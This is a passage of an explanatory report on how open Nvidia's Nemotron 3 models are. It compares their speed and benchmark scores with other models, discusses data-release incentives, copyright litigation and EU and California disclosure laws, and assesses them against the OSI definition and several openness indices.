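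Artificial Analysis says the gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. The gap was at least that large for models people could download, because Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led the models whose weights were already out. Meta had released Muse Spark Open twelve days earlier, so even if it is the most capable American open model, as Meta claims, it doesn't seem to lead open models overall.

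Part of the increase may come from the tests themselves. Artificial Analysis now draws 60% of the index from tests with private questions or answers, up from less than half. If some open models were trained on public tests, they would lose that advantage here. But closed models also improved quickly in the autumn, and the announcement doesn't separate the two causes. Private tests would be especially useful for Ultra, since Nvidia's dataset lists raise doubts about several public tests.

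Ultra's clearest advantage is speed. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured it at more than 300 tokens per second on a server run by the hosting company DeepInfra, while hosts generally serve Chinese models of similar size at 50–100. At those speeds, an agent that writes 50,000 tokens while repairing a program would finish in under three minutes with Ultra and in 8 to 17 minutes with the Chinese models. The comparison somewhat overstates Ultra's advantage, because DeepInfra's server wasn't yet open to the public and may have had few other users.

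Nvidia ran its own comparison on identical chips, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 64,000. It measured the total output of a busy server rather than the speed for one user.

| Compared with | Active parameters | Ultra's output per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 40 billion | 5.9 times as high |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | 4.8 times as high |
| Qwen 3.5 | 17 billion | 1.6 times as high |

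Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, more than any of the three, so it does more arithmetic per token. It is still faster because it uses Mamba layers in place of most attention layers. Attention layers store information about every earlier token and read it again for each new one, which slows the server and takes up memory that could be used to serve other users. Ultra's speed advantage should therefore be smaller for short questions with short answers.

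The software may also explain some of the difference. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia ran its own model on TensorRT-LLM, its in-house program for serving models, and the others on vLLM, free software developed outside the company. A buyer should time the models on its own tasks, with the software it plans to use.

### Why developers publish different things

Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and other companies need chips to train and run open models, including models that compete with Nemotron. If another lab uses Nvidia's data to build a better model than Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia loses little and may sell more hardware. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it would lose customers if a lab used its data to build a better one.

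Nvidia's planned spending suggests that it sees open models as a serious part of its business. Wired reported in March 2026 that the company would spend $26 billion on them over five years, according to a financial filing. That is about 1,500 times the estimated $17 million it would cost to rent enough H100s to pretrain Ultra once. The budget would also have to cover staff, experiments, failed runs and much larger models, but it is still far more than a few more releases of Ultra's size would need.

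OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing GPT-OSS. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune (2025) that the company wanted to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible". Its president, Greg Brockman, told VentureBeat that OpenAI sees the models as "complementary to our other products". For example, a bank that can't send some documents to an outside server might use GPT-OSS for those and pay for a stronger closed model for other work. OpenAI can pursue both aims without publishing the training data, and a rival with that data could more easily make a competing product.

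OpenAI postponed GPT-OSS in July 2025 because of security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Before publishing the weights, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, according to the GPT-OSS model card, to see what an attacker might achieve.

This is a good reason for caution about releasing weights but a weaker one for withholding data. Most pretraining text is already on the public web, and a dataset can't write a plan for an attack on request, as a model might. A developer might reasonably withhold a few datasets, such as the dangerous material its filters removed, but that wouldn't justify withholding Wikipedia articles or mathematics problems.

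Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has warned against closed AI. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes an essay of more than 6,000 words in which he sets Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) presents Meta's August releases as a challenge to rivals that keep their best systems closed. Yet Meta keeps its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed too. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on AI, gave security and performance as the reasons.

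Wang also wants open AI development to stay centred on the United States, and would be pleased to see Chinese developers use Muse Spark Open. Releasing the weights is enough to serve that aim, because developers who build on a model tend to adopt the software and working habits that go with it, whether or not they know what data it was trained on.

In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company loses nothing by publishing papers and releasing models, and that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work. This fits DeepSeek's detailed reports. It also suggests why the training data stays private, since DeepSeek could lose an advantage by releasing it. Competitors can copy a learning rate in a minute, but collecting and cleaning trillions of tokens takes a large team and a lot of computing, so a company that publishes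 its corpus saves them much of that work.

Copyright law gives all of these companies another reason to withhold data, because it treats training on a text and distributing copies of it as separate acts. A court could accept the training as fair use and still rule against offering the same pages for public download. A developer that keeps its corpus private has to defend only the training. This is probably one reason Nvidia published a list of references to GitHub code instead of the code itself.

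### The authors' lawsuit against Nvidia

Three authors, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, sued Nvidia in federal court in California in March 2024. They said Nvidia had trained its NeMo Megatron models on Books3, a collection of about 196,640 pirated books that included theirs. Nvidia denied infringing their copyright and argued that the training was fair use.

In January 2026 the authors expanded the complaint, alleging that Nvidia employees had contacted Anna's Archive, a site that offers pirated books and papers, to ask about fast access to its collection. At that point the court had not ruled on these allegations or on fair use. NeMo Megatron is several years older than Nemotron 3, so a ruling against Nvidia wouldn't by itself mean that the newer datasets contain pirated books, but it could make the company more careful about what it publishes.

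The case also shows how openness can help people sue. Nvidia had said that it trained NeMo Megatron on The Pile, a public dataset that included Books3, so the authors could search it for their own books. A writer who suspects that DeepSeek used a novel has no such dataset to search and may have to rely on whether the model can recite passages from it.

Nvidia has kept naming its sources. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* says that Crawl++, one part of the pretraining mixture, contains Reddit datasets. Reddit has sued Anthropic over the alleged use of its users' posts, so Nvidia must have known that the mention could attract attention. Most of its rivals avoid that risk by describing their sources only as "web data".

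### What the EU and California require

The EU and California require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not the data itself. A summary is much less useful to someone who wants to search the text or train on it.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they trained them. Under Article 53, a developer must publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. It asks for:

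- the size of each type of data, in very broad ranges
- the names of large public datasets
- whether the developer used licensed or other private data
- the most important websites it collected text from, generally the top 10% of domains by amount of content
- whether it used data from its own users
- which models generated any synthetic data

For text, the highest range is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would cover both Ultra's training data and a corpus three times as large. Nvidia's model cards are more precise, because they give token counts for many collections and name hundreds of datasets. But a blogger could use the EU list of websites to check whether a particular site was among the biggest sources, which the cards don't show.

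Meta has published a summary for the first Muse Spark. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, which rates these documents, reviewed it in July 2026. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the document as a whole 72 for transparency, but only 48 for usefulness and 35 for accessibility. Its section of general information about the model gets 62 for completeness. Readers apparently still have to do much of the work of finding and interpreting the summary.

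The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. It looks doubtful that Muse Spark Open qualifies, although Kitson suggests it does. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use or require some users to get a separate licence, and the Muse licence has "limited commercial terms". Muse Glimmer, released under Apache-2.0, is a better candidate for the exemption.

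The exemption also doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Ultra's pretraining took about 6.6 × 10²⁴, or two thirds of that. Ultra may therefore stay below the limit, although RL and some other work also count. Muse Spark Open would cross the limit in pretraining alone at about 40 trillion tokens, but Meta's announcement doesn't include the token count.

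Even a developer that qualifies for the exemption must publish the summary of its training content and follow the copyright rules. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 and can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-OSS came out three days after the August 2025 cutoff, so OpenAI doesn't get the extra time for it.

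California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who offer generative AI to people in the state, free or paid. They must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their website, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and the dates of collection. They must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether they used synthetic data.

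A developer can comply with these laws by stating that its data includes copyrighted books, without naming one. An author would learn that a claim might be worth investigating, but not whether a particular novel was included. A hospital looking for the source of a wrong dose would learn even less. Both would learn more from the downloadable part of Nvidia's corpus than from anything the laws require, as long as Nvidia grants them access and its terms allow their search.

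## Whether Nemotron 3 counts as open-source AI

Nemotron 3 doesn't meet the best-known definition of open-source AI, mainly because Nvidia's training code and its description of the training data are both incomplete. It still comes much closer than the weights-only releases of other large companies. On one index of openness, Nvidia's Super models score just below fully open models, whose developers publish the weights, the complete training data and the training code.

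### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the non-profit behind the standard definition of open-source software. In October 2024 it published a separate definition for AI. It says that people must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer therefore has to publish:

- the weights, on terms the OSI has approved
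- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model, under OSI-approved licences
- enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system"

The wording on data is a compromise that lets developers withhold some of the data but requires them to describe all of it, including where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also say where to get any data that is public or for sale. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* requires developers to share any data that others may freely copy, change and pass on, which makes the rule stricter than many summaries suggest. A developer could keep hospital records private, for example, but not a dataset it was free to publish.

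In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, Nvidia promises to release all data that it has the right to redistribute, which is very similar to this rule. The table compares what Nvidia published with each requirement.

| Requirement | What Nvidia published | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on approved terms | Base and final models, under OpenMDW-1.1 for Ultra and Nvidia's own licence for Nano and Super | Not for Nano and Super; for Ultra, if the OSI approves OpenMDW |
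| Complete code | Apache-2.0 recipes, without all of Ultra's post-training | Partly |
| Description of all data | Names of hundreds of datasets, often without sizes or filter settings | Partly |
| Where to get public and purchasable data | Names of datasets and vendors, often without dates or versions | Mostly |
| All freely shareable data | Roughly three quarters of all tokens, some only as references | Unclear |

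The OSI's hardest requirement to meet is that a skilled person could build an equivalent system. A team trying to rebuild Super would have to guess the dataset weights and some of the filtering, and find replacements for the missing data. The OSI doesn't say how similar the rebuilt model must be to the original, but without most of the GitHub code, it would probably be noticeably worse at programming.

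On this reading, none of the three models meets the definition. This verdict is unofficial because the OSI doesn't review individual systems. While the OSI was preparing the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, Olmo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

Nvidia could fix many of the problems by publishing its dataset weights, version dates and filter settings, without releasing more training text. These are facts about Nvidia's own work, so other people's copyright is no reason to withhold them.

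### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three classes. To reach a class, a developer must publish everything listed for that class and any below it under open licences.

| Class | What it adds | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, documentation of the model and data | Published |
| II: Open Tooling | Code for training, running and testing the model, test data, supporting software | Mostly published |
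| I: Open Science | Training data, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints, research paper | Partly published |

Ultra clearly belongs in Class III, and on a generous reading it reaches Class II. Some of the testing code may be missing. Ultra's model card lists six evaluations, including BrowseComp and PinchBench, that Nvidia's public tools don't yet support. Nvidia ran these with either the tests' official open code or internal software that it plans to publish later. The incomplete post-training recipe is a bigger obstacle to Class II. Nano and Super are harder to place because it isn't clear that Nvidia's own licence counts as open.

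Ultra doesn't qualify for Class I, which requires the full training data and checkpoints from the middle of training. Nvidia has published more checkpoints since Ultra came out. According to *LLM Info*, it put five models with "Teacher" in their names on Hugging Face on 14 August 2026 without announcing them. They appeared three days after Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, so they may be teachers for that model rather than for Ultra. If they are Ultra's, they would fill part of the gap in its post-training recipe, but they wouldn't help anyone study its pretraining.

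### Scores on the openness indices

The Artificial Analysis Openness Index is the only one of these tests with published scores for Nemotron 3. Artificial Analysis gives each model up to 18 points, then converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100. In early December 2026, Olmo 3.1 32B Think was tied for the top score, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was just behind.

| | Maximum | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
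|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights and their licence | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Access to the training data | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Licence for the training data | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Description of the method, and training code | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Index score | 100 | 89 | 83 |

Nemotron 3 Super had the same score of 83 on the index when it came out on 11 March 2026. Only models from two research organisations, Ai2 and MBZUAI, scored higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). heise online's *Innovative and almost completely open-source* reports that Nano also did well. A model with downloadable weights and an unrestrictive licence but nothing else would score 33.

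The six-point gap between Super VL and Olmo comes entirely from access to data. Under Artificial Analysis's specification for the index, a developer gets two of the three points for pretraining data if it describes all its sources and releases more than 1 trillion tokens. Nvidia has released about 12 trillion, but it would need to publish all its pretraining data to get the third point.

The scores also don't reflect an important difference in the data licences. Super VL and Olmo both get one point, even though Ai2 lets anyone share its data if they give credit and Nvidia doesn't let users share its main web datasets. The index doesn't separately measure gated access or Nvidia's right to withdraw the data.

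Based on Artificial Analysis's criteria, Ultra would probably score between 72 and 83, though this is an estimate and not a published score. Ultra should match Super VL on weights and data, but Nvidia says the public recipe doesn't fully replicate Ultra's RL. If Artificial Analysis decided that the recipe therefore wasn't end-to-end, Ultra would lose two points for code.

The European Open Source AI Index, hosted at Radboud University in the Netherlands, rates models on 14 criteria, including documentation of the data, access to weights, training code, scientific papers and licences. Its *Llama Nemotron* page, from December 2025, rates an older Nvidia model based on Meta's Llama and marks the base model's data as undisclosed. Applying that mark to Nemotron 3 would be unfair. Part of the Llama Nemotron rating may also be wrong, because the model card link leads to NexusRaven, another company's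 model.

Ultra should meet the index's criteria for data because Nvidia publishes a long list of its sources. According to *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), the index accepts any one of a list of sources, the exact data mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. Ultra would do worse on licences, because the index checks whether OSI-approved licences cover the whole project, including the data.

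Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies, but Nvidia isn't one of them. Most of the 13 scored poorly on disclosing how they acquired their training data and what it contains, so Nvidia's dataset lists are unusually informative for a large developer.

### What the fully open models add

Three families of fully open language models, Olmo, Apertus and K2, share the top score of 89 on the Artificial Analysis index. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, makes Olmo. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL made Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. LLM360, a project at the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, makes K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

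The table compares their pretraining with that of Nano and Ultra. The last column uses the same rule of thumb as the earlier estimates for Nvidia's models.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
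| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3.2 billion | 25 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

Ultra has almost eight times as many total parameters as Apertus 70B, but pretraining the two took about the same computation because Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, while Ultra uses only a tenth. Apertus shows that a developer can publish the full training data even for a very large training run.

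Ai2 has since released Olmo 3.1 and LLM360 has released K2 Think V2, both with further post-training. Olmo 3 also comes in a smaller version with 7 billion parameters, and Apertus in one with 8 billion.

Besides the complete data, all three projects publish checkpoints saved during pretraining. These let researchers see when a model learned a skill or test new data at different points in training, as Nvidia did with its unpublished copies of Nano.

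Ai2 and LLM360 also publish training logs, which record measurements such as the loss throughout the run. Full logs from Ultra's pretraining would help other researchers look for the cause of its second failure. Marin, an open project led by Stanford researchers, goes further by planning and running its experiments in public, so outsiders can see the ideas that didn't work.

Complete training data also makes tools like Ai2's OlmoTrace possible. OlmoTrace finds passages in the training data that match parts of an Olmo model's answer word for word. A hospital looking for the source of a wrong dose could search Olmo's data this way in seconds, but it would have to build its own search for Nano.

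Nvidia's advantage is capability. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis called Super "substantially more intelligent than any other model with comparable openness". Super scored 12 points higher than Nano on the version of its Intelligence Index then in use.

By December, even Nvidia's larger model, Ultra, was well behind the best open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* gives it 12 on the current, harder version of the index, half the median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which has only 15 billion parameters, scores 11. Super VL scores 14, and the leaderboard shows no current intelligence scores for Olmo, Apertus or K2. Super VL is still a sensible choice for someone who wants both a capable model and a lot of its training data, but it is now much less capable than the best weights-only models.

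### The case for accepting partial data

The OSI argues that requiring complete data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Many laws let developers train on data that they can't pass on to others, such as medical records. An article on All Things Open, a site about open-source technology, gives the further example of EU copyright law, whose exceptions for text and data mining allow AI training but not redistribution of the copyrighted texts. If the definition required redistribution, a developer that trained on these texts couldn't meet it without breaking the law.

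European research groups that receive substantial public money to build open models also face copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty, according to Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026).

Some supporters of the OSI's approach have published a lot of data themselves. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* quotes Stella Biderman, head of the research group EleutherAI, who called the definition "a necessary step". EleutherAI trained Pythia, one of the models that passed the volunteers' checks, on The Pile. That dataset included pirated books, so publishing all of a model's data evidently doesn't make the data lawful to distribute.

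The argument justifies withholding some data, but it doesn't show that Nvidia has published everything it lawfully could. Contracts with vendors are a good reason to withhold HackerRank's coding problems, but they don't explain why Nvidia withholds its crawl of web pages in 15 languages other than English, which comes from the same source as its published English web text. Translated or foreign pages may carry different legal risks, but Nvidia doesn't give that as a reason. Nvidia also withholds the partly trained copies of its own models.

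Apertus is further evidence that a large developer can publish more. Its makers chose data with publication in mind and respected website owners' opt-outs, even for pages crawled before the owners opted out. This approach means giving up some useful text. Nvidia could make the same choice, but it would have to build its models differently rather than just upload more files.

### The case for requiring all of it

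The European Open Source AI Index argues that people outside the developer should be able to understand, audit and reproduce a model, which requires access to its data, code, weights and methodology. It uses the term "false openness" for releases with an open licence but private data or code.

Two of the index's founders, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, studied 45 text and image systems for a 2024 paper on "open-washing", which means presenting a system as more open than it is. They found that developers often used "open source" for models that were open-weight at best. DataEthics discusses the paper in an article that accuses Meta of open-washing and counts full access to the datasets as part of transparency. *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data*, which *BigDATAwire* published the day the OSI's definition came out in 2024, says the lack of a data requirement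 leaves a gap that someone will eventually have to fill.

This criticism is strongest when a developer releases only weights. Nvidia's release is harder to judge because researchers can do a lot with the 12 trillion released tokens but can't use them to show that something is absent from the training data.

The index is less strict than this argument because it accepts a list of sources as sufficient disclosure. Such a list helps an author check whether Nvidia used Books3, but it doesn't help someone trying to reproduce the model. A reader could easily misread a good data rating as meaning that the full dataset is available.

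### Removing one source and retraining

A practical task can test both views. Suppose a newspaper objects to AI training on its articles, and a university wants to know how much worse a model would be without them. The university would have to find the articles, remove them, train a model on the remaining text, and compare it with a model trained on everything.

Nvidia's partial data is enough for this question. The university would train two models of Nano's size on the published text, one with the articles and one without, and could trust the comparison because everything else would be the same. The OSI similarly suggests that users remove non-public data and retrain.

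But at the earlier estimate of $3 per H100-hour, pretraining two models like Nano would cost about $2.5 million. The university couldn't save money by using the finished Nano as the model with the articles, because Nvidia also trained it on other data. Any difference in scores could come from that data rather than the newspaper's articles.

Ai2 released all of the data and code for Olmo 3 7B, so the university can use the published model for comparison and only has to train a version without the newspaper in its training data. At the speed Nvidia measured for Nano on H100s, training on 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 210,000 H100-hours and cost about $630,000. Small differences between the two models could still be due to chance, so a careful team would repeat at least part of the run.

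Starting from a published checkpoint could make the task much cheaper. After the main part of pretraining, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 7B on another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data. If the newspaper's articles appeared only in that stage or later, the university could start from the checkpoint just before it. Repeating the stage would take about 3,500 H100-hours and cost about $11,000, plus the cost of any later stages. Nvidia hasn't published a checkpoint from before Nano's second phase, so the university would have to repeat the whole run.

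Removing the newspaper's content completely is harder with either model. In Nvidia's data, a search for the newspaper's name would miss rephrased articles that no longer mention it, unless each one is linked to its original page. The Qwen models that wrote much of the synthetic text may also have learned from the newspaper, and Alibaba hasn't published their training data. Ai2 has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it used other developers' models to write some of Olmo's post-training data. Even if the university has the complete data and deletes every copy it can find, facts from the articles may remain in text that another model wrote.

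If a newspaper wanted proof that its articles were no longer in the training data, Nvidia's release would be much less useful than Ai2's. A university could confirm this for a model it had retrained itself but not for Nano, because it can't search the datasets Nvidia hasn't published.

### What to call it

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) definition of open-source AI has not settled how people use the term. *AI Openness Report July 2026*, from OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, says that the OSI's definition "did not gain support" and that measuring a model's components separately is probably better. The report overstates the lack of support, since Mozilla, EleutherAI and Bloomberg's engineering team endorsed the definition. But it is probably right about components, because a single label can't show that Nvidia's code is easy to reuse while its web data is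 not.

Descriptions of Nemotron's openness vary. heise online calls Nano "almost completely open-source", and *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* describes Ultra as "among the most open developed by anyone". In August 2026, Nvidia itself used the more modest term "open-weight" and added that it also publishes datasets and recipes. "Open-weight, with most of the training data" is more accurate than "open source".

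If a city asks for an "open-source" model in a tender, one supplier could offer Nemotron 3 and another could object that it doesn't qualify. The city can avoid the dispute by stating what it needs. If it wants to run the model on its own computers and change it, Nemotron 3 Ultra and many weights-only models would do. If it wants auditors to search everything the developer trained the model on, it should ask for the complete training data, which would rule out Nemotron 3 but not Olmo or Apertus.
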